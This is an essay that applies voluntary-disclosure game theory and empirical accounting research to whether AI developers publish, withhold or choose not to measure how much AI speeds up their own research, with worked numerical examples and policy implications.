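A developer may have more than one number that bears on its research speedup, such as an estimate from employees' timesheets and another from a trial in which some teams worked without AI. Chan and colleagues' list of about fourteen metrics would give it a wider choice. Pae (2005) extended Dye's model to a firm that can learn up to two pieces of information and may publish either, both or neither. *Not Only What but also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2011; final version 2014) added a second date on which the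 firm can learn and disclose.

Publishing one good figure does not end outsiders' suspicion, because the developer may be withholding a worse one. Suppose that each figure equals the true speedup plus an error, and that true speedups and errors both follow bell curves as wide as the earlier spread from 1x to 3x. Outsiders who saw two figures would value the developer at the average of those figures and their initial estimate of 2x. If the developer publishes one figure of 3x and outsiders know that it has no other, they value it at 2.5x. If they instead think there is a 75% chance that it has a second figure, they guess that this figure is about 2.11x and value the developer at 2.37x. A developer whose second figure is below 2.11x withholds it.

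Withholding a second figure works only if outsiders are unsure whether it exists. If only developers with something to hide published a single figure, outsiders would know that a second one existed and would assume the worst about it until the developer published it too.

Guttman and colleagues prove that, after the second date, outsiders value a firm that has published exactly one figure more highly if it published late than if it published early. This holds even though a firm that publishes early might seem to have less to hide.

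To see why, suppose two developers have each published 3x and nothing else, one at the first date and the other at the second. Suppose also that a developer with only one figure at the first date publishes it if it is above 1.8x. If the late developer knew its unpublished figure at the first date and learned the 3x only later, the unpublished figure must be below 1.8x, or the developer would have published it then. Outsiders can therefore rule out an old unpublished figure between 1.8x and 2.11x for the late developer. They can't rule it out for the early developer, which had no reason to add a lower number to the 3x it had published.

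Ruling out those figures helps the late developer by raising outsiders' average guess. It lowers the average of the figures the developer might be hiding, but it also raises the chance that the developer has no second figure. The second effect is always larger, because the excluded figures are below outsiders' average guess of 2.11x, and removing below-average items from a group raises its average.

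The early developer's position also gets worse with time. Guttman and colleagues show that after a firm publishes one figure, outsiders keep lowering their estimate of a second, unpublished figure, because the firm has had longer to learn it.

### When a developer has had time to measure

The same erosion affects a developer that has published nothing. Outsiders can't see whether it has measured its speedup, but they can see that it has had months of data and a staff able to analyse them, so *p* rises. Suppose *p* starts at 0.5, and each quarter 30% of the developers that still have no figure obtain one. The formula gives these thresholds.

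| Quarters passed (about) | *p* | Disclosure threshold, and value of silence | Share of developers still silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.83x | 71% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 1.75x | 60% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.67x | 50% |
| 3 | 0.84 | 1.57x | 40% |
| 5 | 0.91 | 1.46x | 30% |
| 7 | 0.96 | 1.33x | 20% |

The one-shot formula still works at each date because the threshold only falls. A developer with a figure above today's threshold would have disclosed it by now, so the silent group still consists of developers with no figure and those with figures below the threshold.

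Silence loses value as *p* rises, slowly at first and then faster. The threshold drops by 0.16x as *p* goes from 0.5 to 0.75, and by 0.33x over the smaller rise from 0.75 to 0.96. A developer that measures 1.5x at the start can hide it for about four quarters, until *p* reaches 0.89, and then publishes it because outsiders would otherwise assume something worse. Middle-range figures therefore come out late, and a figure published after a long silence is likely to be lower than one published early.

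Rivals can speed this up. *Voluntary Disclosure with Evolving News* (Aghamolla and An, 2019) summarises Dye and Sridhar (1995), who studied several firms whose chances of being informed are related. Each firm that discloses lowers the price of the firms that remain silent, and disclosures can come in herds. Suppose outsiders don't know how hard it is to measure a research speedup. They think it equally likely that measurement is easy and 96% of developers have a figure, or that it is hard and 50% do. This makes *p* 0.73 and the threshold 1.68x. When one rival publishes a figure, outsiders think it more likely that measurement is easy, so *p* rises to 0.80 and the threshold drops to 1.62x. If a second rival publishes, the threshold drops to 1.54x. A developer's silence becomes riskier because others have shown that the measurement can be done, whatever their figures are.

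A research speedup changes as models improve, so last year's measurement is a poor guide to the current speedup at a developer that has since started using a much better model. After a major release, outsiders may again doubt that the developer has a current figure. How much they should doubt this depends on how quickly the developer could repeat the analysis, which they probably don't know.

Aghamolla and An study a firm whose value changes between two dates. The firm always knows its value and stays silent only to avoid the cost of disclosing it. A firm at the first-date threshold publishes even though this lowers its price that day. If it then stays silent at the second date, outsiders will start from the published figure rather than from the lower average of firms that have been silent throughout. A developer that expects its speedup to fall back might likewise publish now so that its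 next silence hurts it less. If a developer publishes regularly, however, outsiders come to expect the next figure.

### Audiences that misread what a developer publishes

Most of the models above assume that outsiders read a published figure correctly. A developer might report a research speedup in a long technical document, with caveats about what counted as progress and which teams took part. Even if the developer knows the true figure, readers could take away a number that is too high or too low. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* adds such misreading to Dye's game as a random error between the firm's true value and what investors take from its report. The equilibrium is still unique, the disclosure threshold is never higher than without the error, and firms disclose more as the error grows.

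A cruder kind of misreading has the same effect. Suppose that a quarter of the time outsiders can't understand the developer's report and learn only that it published something, so they value it at the average of all developers that publish. At *p* = 0.75, the threshold then falls from 1.67x to 1.49x. A developer at 1.49x expects outsiders to read its figure correctly three quarters of the time and to value it at 2.25x the rest of the time. That averages 1.68x, which is also the value of staying silent. Weaker figures become worth publishing because outsiders sometimes value them at the higher average, and the share of developers that publish rises from 50% to 57%.

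When outsiders can misread disclosures, the chance that a firm discloses depends on how widely values vary, unlike in the standard model. With wider variation, a misreading matters relatively less, outsiders can judge the weakest disclosing firm more accurately, and firms disclose less. If cost is the reason for silence and there is no misreading, wider variation leads to more disclosure. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* suggests that researchers could use this difference to tell the two causes of silence apart.

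When disclosure is costly and there is misreading, every firm discloses if the cost is small enough. If the cost is larger, there are two equilibria, and in one of them more firms disclose when the cost is higher. In that equilibrium, investors expect nearly every firm to disclose and think very badly of those that don't. A firm will accept a higher cost only if silence is even worse for it, which happens when fewer firms are silent.

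A firm that could secretly make its report harder to read accurately would also gain by doing so. Outsiders know that a firm with a very low value would not have published, so when they read a very low number, they assume that error explains much of why it is so low. They have no such reason to discount a high number.

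## Tests of the model in laboratories and on real firms

The thresholds above assume that developers hide a figure whenever hiding it benefits them, and that outsiders draw the right conclusion from silence. Economists have tested both assumptions in laboratory experiments, where people play sellers and buyers, and on the earnings forecasts of listed companies.

### Silence in the laboratory

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides which players receive information, and so knows which silent players are ignorant and which are hiding something. King and Wallin (1991), in *Voluntary Disclosures When Seller Level of Information Is Unknown*, studied the Dye and Jung–Kwon problem in the laboratory, with buyers who could not tell how much the seller knew. Dickhaut, Ledyard and colleagues (2003), in *Information management and valuation*, studied "sanitized disclosure", in which a seller reports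 good news and leaves out bad news. They distinguished sophisticated bidders, who allow for the omissions and are the only kind in Dye's model, from naive bidders, who don't.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the simpler case in which everyone knows that the sender holds the information. The sender decides whether to reveal this private information, and the receiver must then act on what the sender reveals or on the sender's silence. In theory, unraveling should be complete, but senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not skeptical enough about what the senders withheld.

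Jin and colleagues also asked players in the experiment what they believed. Receivers acted in line with their stated beliefs, so their mistake was in what they thought silence meant, not in how they acted on that belief. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and on average those expectations were about right.

The finding that receivers were too trusting applies "in the absence of repeated feedback". People who repeatedly find out what silent senders were hiding may learn to be more skeptical, but outsiders almost never find out what a silent AI developer had measured.

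Partial disclosure creates a further difficulty. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, another laboratory study, gives the example of a company that sells in Boston and New York but tells investors only about New York. An investor who considers the omission should suspect that Boston is doing worse. The same reasoning applies to a developer that publishes the share of its code that AI writes but not its research speedup. An outsider has to notice that the speedup figure is missing before becoming suspicious, and also has to decide whether the developer could have produced one.

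### What a trusting audience is worth to a silent developer

To see how much trust matters, suppose that speedups are again spread evenly from 1x to 3x, but some outsiders naively value every silent developer at 2x, the overall average. The rest reason as they do in Dye's model, and a developer's valuation is the average of all outsiders' valuations.

Suppose every developer has measured its speedup and everyone knows this, so *p* is 1. If half the outsiders are naive, developers with speedups below 1.67x stay silent. Sophisticated outsiders correctly assume that silent developers average 1.33x, while naive outsiders assume 2x. Outsiders therefore value a silent developer at the midpoint, 1.67x, so a developer with exactly that speedup is indifferent between disclosing it and staying silent. A third of all developers hide a speedup they have measured.

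When *p* is 1 and a share *n* of outsiders is naive, the threshold is *n*/(1 + *n*) of the way up the range. Dye's threshold without naive outsiders is *s*/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the square root of the share of ignorant developers. The two thresholds are equal when *n* equals *s*. If half the audience is naive, a hiding developer therefore gets the same protection as it would if a quarter of developers were truly ignorant. If a tenth is naive, the protection is the same as with one ignorant developer in a hundred.

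| Share of outsiders who are naive | Threshold at *p* = 0.75 | Threshold at *p* = 0.96 | Threshold at *p* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.67x | 1.33x | 1x |
| 10% | 1.70x | 1.40x | 1.18x |
| 25% | 1.75x | 1.52x | 1.40x |
| 50% | 1.84x | 1.71x | 1.67x |

Naive outsiders make the biggest difference when *p* is high, which is when silence ought to be most damaging. For silence to stay worth 1.67x, a quarter of developers must be ignorant if all outsiders are sophisticated, but one in seven is enough if a quarter of outsiders are naive, and none need be if half are. The last column also shows that an audience that stays half naive will never value a developer's silence below 1.67x, however sure outsiders become that the developer has had time to measure.

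The averaging assumption may fail if a few sophisticated investors set a company's valuation, because everybody else's mistakes may then hardly affect it. A developer that cares about public opinion, or about many customers and job applicants, is closer to the case in the table. The direction of the mistake also depends on what the developer wants. If it wants to reassure a regulator, a trusting regulator underestimates the speedup.

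### How to tell ignorance from withholding

Outside the laboratory, researchers aren't told which silent firms knew something. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski call Dye's *p* "latent", meaning that nobody observes it directly, and say that it may differ between companies. They give this as one reason the model had been hard to test on real firms.

No method can tell from silence alone whether a single firm is uninformed or withholding its figure. A group of firms is more informative, because the model predicts that every informed firm with a figure above the threshold will publish. Suppose a researcher somehow knows that the threshold is a speedup of 1.67x, that two thirds of all developers exceed it, and that only half of all developers have published. Then a quarter of the developers above the threshold are silent, and under the model they must not know their figures. If ignorance is equally common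 among developers below the threshold, *p* is 0.75, and the other silent developers are withholding poor figures.

Researchers studying earnings can learn how many firms had good news, because listed companies later report their actual results. Without such a check, researchers have to rely on an assumption. The simplest version, in *Estimating Disclosure Models*, a set of Stanford slides by Marinovic (2020), is that figures follow a bell curve. The frequency of silence then depends only on *p*, so a researcher can calculate *p* from the share of silent firms, and then use *p* to calculate the share that are hiding something.

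The result depends on the assumed shape. Suppose half of all developers are silent.

| Assumed spread of speedups | Implied *p* | Share of silent developers that are hiding a figure |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 0.72 | 44% |
| Even, from 1x to 3x | 0.75 | 50% |
| Lopsided, with most developers near 1x | 0.82 | 65% |

The data are identical in all three rows, but a researcher who picked the lopsided spread would report that most silent developers were hiding something, while one who picked the bell curve would report that most were not.

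Firms may also stay silent because publishing is costly. Bertomeu, Liang and Marinovic (2022), in *A Primer on Structural Estimation in Accounting Research*, describe a method by Cheynel and Liu-Watts for estimating this cost without assuming how the figures are distributed across firms. It compares the lowest published figure with the average figure of the silent firms. The researcher can work out that average if the average of all firms is known.

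Suppose that the overall average is 2x and that half of developers publish. If the published figures run from 1.67x to 3x and average 2.33x, the silent half must average 1.67x. The lowest publisher is valued no higher than a silent developer, as in Dye's model, and publishing appears to cost nothing. If the published figures run from 2x to 3x and average 2.5x, the silent half must average 1.5x. Developers just under 2x accept a valuation of 1.5x by staying silent, which makes sense only if publishing would cost them about 0.5x. Half of developers are silent in both cases, but cost explains the silence only in the second. Bertomeu and colleagues note that this estimate of the cost stays accurate in large samples even when some firms are uninformed.

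All of these methods are forms of structural estimation, in which the researcher assumes that a model is correct and finds the values that make its predictions best fit the data. In the primer, Bertomeu and colleagues warn that a test of such a model also tests its technical assumptions, such as the shape of the distribution. They add that the most detailed method, which calculates how likely each observation is, can fail because of a single anomaly. The model rules out publishing a figure below the threshold, so one such figure in the data gives the whole sample a probability of zero. They suggest adding some randomness to the model, for example in the cost of publishing.

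### Estimates from earnings forecasts

The main study of this kind on real firms is *How often do managers withhold information?* (Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic, 2020). It uses managers' annual forecasts of their own firms' earnings, which managers in the United States are free to publish or withhold. It estimates that managers face a disclosure friction 35% of the time, that informed managers withhold what they know 17% of the time, and that silent managers are informed 24% of the time.

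Out of every 100 cases, a friction prevents the manager from publishing in 35, and the manager chooses to withhold in about 11 of the other 65. The manager is therefore concealing something in about 24% of the 46 silences, and the friction accounts for the rest. Bertomeu and colleagues also estimate that withholding raises investors' uncertainty about earnings by only 3%. They estimate that concern for the share price reduces withholding by a third, because investors become more skeptical of managers who publish nothing.

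Marinovic's simple formula, applied to the same 46% silence rate, implies that about 47% of silent managers would be hiding something, nearly twice the published estimate. Part of the difference probably comes from how the fuller model accounts for long silences. Marinovic points out that if the one-shot game simply repeated each year, a firm's silence this year would not help predict whether it will be silent next year. In practice, a firm that published last year is likely to publish again, and one that was silent is likely to stay silent. The fuller model therefore allows a manager who lacks information one year to be more likely to lack it the next.

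Managers have another reason to hide what they know if ignorance tends to last. Marinovic's slides use a 50% chance that an uninformed manager will be uninformed again next year, and a 20% chance that an informed one will become uninformed. With those odds, suppose a developer has a 0.75 chance of holding a figure this year, cares equally about this year's valuation and next year's, and would measure a new speedup next year. If it publishes now, outsiders will see an 80% chance that it has a figure next year, and will value silence then at 1.62x. If it stays silent now, they will put that chance at 66% and value silence next year at 1.74x. Because seeming uninformed now raises next year's valuation if it is silent then, the developer hides figures up to about 1.72x, although outsiders value its silence this year at only 1.67x.

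The model in the slides also assumes that each year's figure is independent of the last, which Marinovic calls a strong assumption. Under this assumption, a firm that hides only bad figures would publish in its good years, so a long silence suggests that it has no figures. Suppose that a quarter of developers never measure their speedup, while the rest measure it every year and hide anything below 1.67x. If the figures are independent, a developer that measures is silent in one year out of three on average, and has a 1 in 243 chance of being silent for five years in a row. About 99% of developers that have been silent for five years would then be ones that never measure. If each developer's figure instead stays the same from year to year, that share is still 50% after five years.

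An earnings forecast is good or bad relative to analysts' expectations, which they reset every year. Research speedups are probably less independent from one year to the next. A developer that is slower than its rivals in one year may well be slower in the next, so a long silence is weaker evidence of ignorance from a developer than from a manager.

The estimates have also changed between versions of the study. The December 2015 version of Marinovic's *How Often Do Managers Withhold Information?* put the frequency of frictions at 30% to 46% and the frequency of withholding at 4.3% to 20.7%. It also rejected strategic reporting for between a third and two thirds of firms, whose managers apparently did not publish and withhold information as Dye's model predicts.

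In the 2015 version, a friction is present when a manager, for outside reasons, "cannot or is not willing to disclose". A company whose lawyers forbid all forecasts, good or bad, therefore has a friction even if its managers know exactly what it will earn. This makes the 35% easier to believe, since it would be strange if managers had no idea of their own firm's earnings a third of the time. The estimates separate silence that is unrelated to the news from silence that depends on it, but they don't show whether a silent manager knew the news. If an AI developer had a fixed rule against publishing internal productivity figures, the method would count it as uninformed even if it had measured its speedup precisely.

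### From earnings to research speedups

The 35% and 24% figures should not be used as base rates for AI developers. Accounting rules define earnings, and firms report the actual figure within months, so a researcher can compare what managers published with every firm's actual earnings. No comparable rule defines a research speedup. One developer might report its engineers' individual uplift of 2x as its research speedup, while another with the same rate of progress reports 1.3x. The lowest published figure would then not mark a common threshold, and nobody could count the developers that had good news and kept quiet. The Cheynel and Liu-Watts method also needs the overall average, which is unknown.

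There are also too few developers. The primer tested three estimation methods on 1,000 simulated datasets at each of several sample sizes, and found little bias in samples of 200 or more observations. Six frontier developers reporting every quarter would take more than eight years to produce 200 observations, and these would not be independent.

The earnings studies assume that managers want a high share price, but a developer may also care how rivals and regulators react. Jansen and Pollak (2014), in *Strategic Disclosure of Demand Information by Duopolists*, analyse two competing firms that may each fail to learn about demand. They show that the firms disclose selectively to influence each other's behaviour in the market. How often a developer stayed silent would therefore not show whether it was hiding low figures from a rival or high ones from a regulator.

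The laboratory findings on trust carry over better because they concern how people react to silence, however the figure is defined. Investors in listed companies learn every year what silent managers had not disclosed. Outsiders who follow AI developers get no such feedback, so they resemble the laboratory players who were not given repeated feedback. This comparison is an inference, since the laboratory players were not professional analysts with money and reputations at stake. Rivals are probably the least trusting audience, because they do similar research and can guess what a silent developer must have noticed.

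Gietzmann and Ostaszewski's method of inferring *p* from a silent firm's valuation is also unreliable when some outsiders are too trusting. If outsiders valued a silent developer at 1.67x, the formula would give a *p* of 0.75, and the developer's claim to have no figure would look plausible. But the valuation would be the same if every developer had measured its speedup and half the outsiders were naive. In that case, an analyst who ignored the outsiders' naivety would wrongly conclude that the developer might have no figure.

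## Choosing whether to measure

The models so far assume that chance determines whether a developer has a figure. A real developer may choose not to run the study, because the result could reveal something unwelcome or create new obligations, and it may hope that outsiders will attribute its silence to ignorance. The weakness of this strategy is that once outsiders believe a developer has no figure, the developer can measure in secret, publish a good result and withhold a bad one.

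The strength of this temptation depends on whether measurement is covert (outsiders cannot see it taking place) or overt (they can).

### The gain from measuring in secret

The developers are the same as before, with speedups spread evenly from 1x to 3x, and none knows more about its own speedup than outsiders do. A study would give a developer its exact speedup, with proof, and publishing the result would be free. The study costs *c*, and knowing the speedup is worth *b* to the developer internally, for example in deciding how many chips to give its research agents. Both are in the same units as the developer's valuation. The developer wants to maximize its average valuation, minus the net cost *c* − *b* if it runs the study.

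If outsiders expect nobody to measure, they estimate a silent developer's speedup at 2x. A developer that measures in secret has an even chance of finding a figure above 2x. Such figures average 2.5x, so publishing one raises outsiders' estimate by 0.5x on average. If the figure is below 2x, the developer says nothing and the estimate stays at 2x. The average gain from measuring is therefore 0.25x, so developers will all continue not to measure only if the net cost of a study is at least that much.

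If outsiders expect every developer to measure, the unraveling argument applies, and they assume that a silent developer has a speedup of 1x. A developer that skips the study is therefore valued at 1x, while one that measures is valued at its true speedup, which averages 2x. Measuring raises the valuation by 1x on average.

The general formula uses a scale where 0 is a 1x speedup and 1 is 3x. If outsiders value silence at *v* on this scale, a developer that measures has a 1 − *v* chance of finding a figure worth publishing, and such figures exceed *v* by (1 − *v*)/2 on average. The expected gain from measuring is therefore (1 − *v*)²/2. In equilibrium *v* is the disclosure threshold x*, which is 1/2 when nobody measures and 0 when everybody does, so the gains are 1/8 and 1/2. Since the scale runs from 1x to 3x, these gains are doubled when converted to speedups, giving 0.25x and 1x.

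| Share of developers that outsiders expect to have measured (*p*) | Value of silence | Average gain from a secret study |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2x | 0.25x |
| 0.5 | 1.83x | 0.34x |
| 0.75 | 1.67x | 0.44x |
| 0.96 | 1.33x | 0.69x |
| 1 | 1x | 1x |

When the net cost is between 0.25x and 1x, ignorance and measurement can both sustain themselves. At 0.5x, a developer that outsiders expect to be ignorant would pay 0.5x to gain 0.25x, so it doesn't measure. A developer that outsiders expect to have measured would save 0.5x by skipping the study and lose 1x, so it measures. (The sums also balance if outsiders expect about 83% of developers to measure. That outcome is fragile, since a slightly higher expectation would make every developer want to measure, and a slightly lower one would make none of them want to.)

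Golding (1982), in *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information*, a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission, also found multiple equilibria among sellers who can pay to test their products. He concluded that firms never test too little and may test too much. Pavan and Tirole (2023), in *Exposure to the Unexpected, Duty of Disclosure, and Contract Design*, call the tendency to gather as much information as others expect "expectation conformity". For AI developers, a norm of measuring could therefore matter as much as the cost of measuring. With the same technology, an industry could end up with every developer publishing a speedup figure or with none having one.

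Developers as a group would be better off if none of them measured. Outsiders are right on average, so valuations average 2x whether or not developers measure, but measuring has a net cost of 0.5x, which leaves developers with 1.5x. A developer that stopped measuring on its own would do worse, because outsiders would take its silence to mean a speedup of 1x.

Suppose each extra 1x of believed speedup adds $1 billion to a developer's value. General ignorance would then last only if a study cost at least $250 million more than it was worth internally. An analysis of existing logs would cost far less than that, though a trial in which many researchers gave up AI for months might come closer.

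The temptation to measure grows with outsiders' uncertainty. If speedups ranged from 1x to 5x, the gains from measuring would double to 0.5x and 2x. The temptation is just as large for a developer that wants to reassure a regulator. If half of outsiders are naive, a developer that skips the study when everyone else measures loses only 0.44x instead of 1x.

Costs also differ between developers, and the model then determines *p*. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) lets each seller draw a private cost of testing. If developers' net costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1.5x, those with a net cost below about 0.28x measure, so *p* is about 0.18 and outsiders value a silent developer at 1.95x. They value a developer with zero net cost at about 2.2x on average. This gain comes from the developers that found the study too expensive, which outsiders value at 1.95x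 although their speedups average 2x.

### Measuring where outsiders can see

Now suppose outsiders can see whether the developer runs the study. If it doesn't, they value it at 2x. If it does, they know it has a figure, so it has to publish whatever it finds, and its valuation averages 2x. On average, the study doesn't raise its valuation, so the developer measures only if *b* is greater than *c*.

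Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022) prove in *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* that an audience always does at least as well when it can't watch a sender gather evidence, if she can buy as much or as little as she likes. The audience's estimate is right on average, so her expected payoff can't exceed the overall average. When the audience is watching, she can secure that average by buying no evidence, and buying any would only reduce her payoff. When it isn't watching, she would still like to commit to buying none, but if evidence is cheap enough she can't resist buying some in secret.

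More transparency about AI research could discourage developers from measuring speedups. If an observer with access to a developer reported only whether a study had taken place, the developer would have one less reason to run it.

If outsiders notice a secret study only some of the time, the gain from measuring secretly falls in proportion to the chance that they notice. With an even chance of being noticed, a developer that outsiders expect to be ignorant gains 0.125x by measuring, rather than the 0.25x it would gain if outsiders never noticed. But partial visibility doesn't help a developer that skips the study when outsiders expect everyone to measure, because they see no study, assume that they missed it, and value the silence at 1x.

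The zero gain from overt measurement also depends on the audience. It holds when a developer's valuation rises linearly with outsiders' estimate of its speedup, but it can fail when outsiders make a yes-or-no decision. *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure* (Shishkin, 2023) studies a receiver who says yes if his estimate clears a bar known only to him. Suppose an investor will fund a developer only if he estimates its speedup at 2.5x or more. Without a study, he estimates 2x and refuses. With a study that gives the exact figure, the developer gets funded a quarter of the time. With a study that shows only whether the speedup is above 2x, it gets funded half the time, because developers that pass average 2.5x. This developer has good reason to measure openly and coarsely. If the investor's bar were 1.8x, he would fund the developer without a study, so an open study could only reduce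 its chance of funding.

### A duty to publish what the developer knows

A rule that makes developers publish every figure they hold has much the same effect as visible measurement. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) state the paradox in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*: "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose". Without the duty, buyers suspect a silent seller of hiding a bad result, so a seller that can test cheaply does so and publishes. If sellers obey such a duty, silence can only mean that the seller hasn't tested, so buyers no longer take it as a sign of a bad result.

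In the running example, a developer under the duty gets its true speedup, which averages 2x, if it measures, and 2x if it doesn't. The average gain is again zero, so the developer measures only if *b* exceeds *c*. A legislator who passes a duty to disclose in order to get more figures could therefore end up with fewer.

It may be better to have fewer figures. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell 1994) concludes that when disclosure is voluntary, people have more incentive to acquire information than is socially desirable, and that it is desirable to require sellers to disclose. In the example, a developer that pays a net cost of 0.5x to prove its speedup mostly moves value between itself and other developers, and the 0.5x is wasted. Under the disclosure duty, it would measure only when the figure was worth more to it than the study cost.

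Shavell reaches a different conclusion for buyers, who may gather useful information only if they are free to stay silent about it. AI developers are buyers as well as sellers. If a developer had to tell chip suppliers that its research speedup had doubled the value of each chip, it would probably pay more for chips, so it would have a reason not to measure the speedup.

Research speedups also matter to people outside any sale. If a government needs the figure to plan, that benefit is not part of the developer's *b*, so a developer that measures only when *b* exceeds *c* will measure too little. The measurement that Shavell identifies as private waste might then be worthwhile.

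His result for sellers has other limits. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* finds that mandatory disclosure no longer gives the best outcome when owners know something about their assets before they investigate, and that voluntary disclosure can do better. AI developers are in this position, since their staff see every day how much the models help. Schweizer, in *Incentives to Acquire Information under Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure*, assumes, like Dye, that nobody can credibly report having found no evidence. He finds that incentives to investigate are generally excessive if the investigating party has all the bargaining power, but can otherwise be too weak even when disclosure is voluntary.

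The paradox also depends on sellers obeying the duty to disclose. Suppose a hidden figure has an even chance of coming to light and the developer faces no fine. If outsiders expect the developer not to have measured, its gain from measuring secretly falls by half, to 0.125x. If they expect everyone to measure, they still value silence at 1x, because they assume that a silent developer is hiding a figure that hasn't come to light. A weakly enforced duty therefore leaves an existing norm of measurement in place, while a perfectly enforced one removes the pressure to measure.

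A duty to measure would avoid the problem, but the studies cost money. Golding considers sellers who can also improve their products. When buyers are poorly informed, average quality is too low. Compulsory testing raises it, so the benefit depends on whether the improvement is worth more than the tests cost. Whitmeyer and Zhang mention a related model by Pae (1999), in which a sender pays a flat cost to learn about a value that is not fixed in advance. A research speedup isn't fixed either, since it depends on how well a developer uses its models, and a developer that never measures may use them badly without knowing it.

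### Choosing which study to run

A developer that decides to measure must also decide how. DeMarzo and colleagues study a seller who privately picks from a set of tests, each of which may fail to give a usable result. Buyers learn which test he took only if he publishes. In equilibrium, he picks the test that minimizes the value buyers place on his good when he publishes nothing, which DeMarzo and colleagues call the minimum principle.

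Suppose two studies cost the same, but one produces a usable figure half of the time and the other three quarters of the time. Outsiders treat silence as a speedup of 1.83x if they expect the less reliable study and 1.67x if they expect the more reliable one. If they expect the less reliable study, a developer that secretly runs the other raises the average speedup outsiders credit it with from 2x to 2.09x, because it has a figure more often and still gets 1.83x when it stays silent. If they expect the more reliable study, switching to the other lowers that average to 1.89x, so only the more reliable study can last as the one outsiders expect.

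Other things equal, the minimum principle favours studies that are more reliable and more informative, but a developer must often trade one quality for the other. For example, a rigorous trial might give the exact speedup but produce a usable figure only half of the time, while a loose study might work 90% of the time but move outsiders' estimate only to somewhere between 1.5x and 2.5x. If the developer stayed silent, outsiders would estimate the speedup at 1.83x with the rigorous trial and 1.74x with the loose study, so a developer that chooses in secret runs the loose study. Outsiders would have learned more from the rigorous trial, which removes about 31% of their initial uncertainty, measured as variance, compared with about 19% for the loose study.

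Developers publish 68% of the time with the loose study and 29% of the time with the rigorous trial. Penno (1997) examined this trade-off in Dye's model by letting the chance of having information depend on its quality. For every relation he considered between the two, better information goes with less frequent disclosure over some range, and for some relations this is true everywhere. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski let managers choose their own *p* and find that those with the least precise forecasts disclose most often, which partly compensates for the uncertainty. A developer that publishes often therefore does not necessarily measure well.

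Before it measures, a developer also gains nothing on average from outsiders being able to tell a 2.8x speedup from a 2.2x one, because it would publish either. DeMarzo and colleagues show that a pass/fail test serves the seller as well as the full measurement if the pass mark is the value outsiders assign to silence. At *p* = 0.75, a study that showed only whether the speedup was above 1.67x would lead outsiders to estimate 2.33x for developers that published a pass and 1.67x for silent ones, and the average would still be 2x. The developer prefers the simple study if it is cheaper or fails less often. Whitmeyer and Zhang find that if finer evidence costs even slightly more, the sender learns only whether the news is good enough to publish.

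Sellers choose a pass mark that is too low for the public. In the example, a regulator who wanted outsiders' valuations to be as accurate as possible would set it at about 2.15x, which would cut the average squared error in those valuations by about a fifth.

In Shishkin's model, where the receiver makes a yes-or-no decision, the sender also chooses a pass/fail test when tests often fail to produce evidence. The pass mark is always higher when she chooses the test covertly than when she chooses it overtly. As tests become more reliable, the covert pass mark falls and the overt one rises. The covert mark falls because a receiver who thinks evidence is usually available is more suspicious of silence, so staying silent after failing a hard test helps the sender less.

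A developer can also keep running studies after the first. Lou (2023), in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, describes a professor who wants a pay rise and shows his dean a favourable result. He could secretly run a second, decisive test and report it only if it succeeded. The dean knows this and discounts the original result. The professor does best with a single, much harder test, which bad research passes one time in 16 instead of three times in eight, because he then has nothing to gain from testing again. A developer that published one good trial would face the same doubt about any later trials. According to Lou, Henry (2009) found that a researcher working in private may do extra research to counter the suspicion that he reports selectively.

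Developers can be selective about what they measure as well as what they disclose. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) models a sender who learns in secret and at no cost. As long as she can prove at least some news that is better than the audience already expects, she reveals everything she has learned, so she influences the audience only by what she chooses not to find out. A developer that measured how quickly its engineers write code, but not how long whole projects take, could publish all it knew and still leave outsiders with a flattering impression.

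### When outsiders can believe that a developer has not measured

A silent developer gets 2x only if outsiders believe it has no figure. In the example, they should believe this if the net cost of a secret study is at least 0.25x.

One is for outsiders to see that no study took place. Sometimes catching a study in progress doesn't help much, for the reason given above. A free and reliable certificate of ignorance, like the one considered earlier, would let them see this. A developer would average 2x whether it measured or kept the certificate, so it would have no reason to measure. Similarly, when the sender in Whitmeyer and Zhang's model can certify her best estimate for free but evidence is costly, she learns nothing and certifies that her best estimate is the average. They find that she gathers evidence only if certifying her estimate costs something, but not too much. In the running example,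 if learning the speedup exactly cost about 0.07x and coarser evidence cost less, the developer would gather evidence only if certification cost between 0.2x and 0.8x.

Ignorance is also more believable if a bad result would be hard to hide. If results had a 50% chance of leaking, a developer that outsiders expect to be ignorant would gain 0.125x by measuring secretly, or $125 million on the earlier assumption. Developers would then stay ignorant if the net cost of a study exceeded that amount.

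A duty triggered by a measured result adds to the expected cost of measuring. Suppose a study has a net cost of $50 million and any developer that measures a speedup above 2.5x must pay for additional safeguards. A quarter of developers would have to pay, so the safeguards would have to cost at least $800 million to raise the expected cost to $250 million, the level at which developers choose not to measure. This assumes that developers have no idea of their speedup beforehand. If each developer knew whether its speedup was above or below 2x, those below would have no reason to fear the duty. A regulator who prefers low speedups would hear from them and should then estimate the silent developers' speedup at 2.5x, because refusing to measure would itself be evidence of a high speedup.

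A developer's most plausible claim of ignorance is that it has some idea how much AI speeds up its research but no precise estimate. Few outsiders would believe that a company whose staff use AI all day has no idea how much it helps, but they may well believe that it has never run a proper trial. Loose measurement can give a developer most of the internal benefit of measuring without producing a figure it could publish.

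A trial that costs 0.4x and is worth 0.25x internally has a net cost of 0.15x, so a developer that outsiders expect to be ignorant would run it in secret. If the developer already has a cheap staff survey worth 0.2x internally, the trial adds only 0.05x of internal value, and its net cost rises to 0.35x. If the survey also leaves the developer nearly as unsure of its true speedup as outsiders are, the developer no longer runs the trial, and silence is worth close to 2x.

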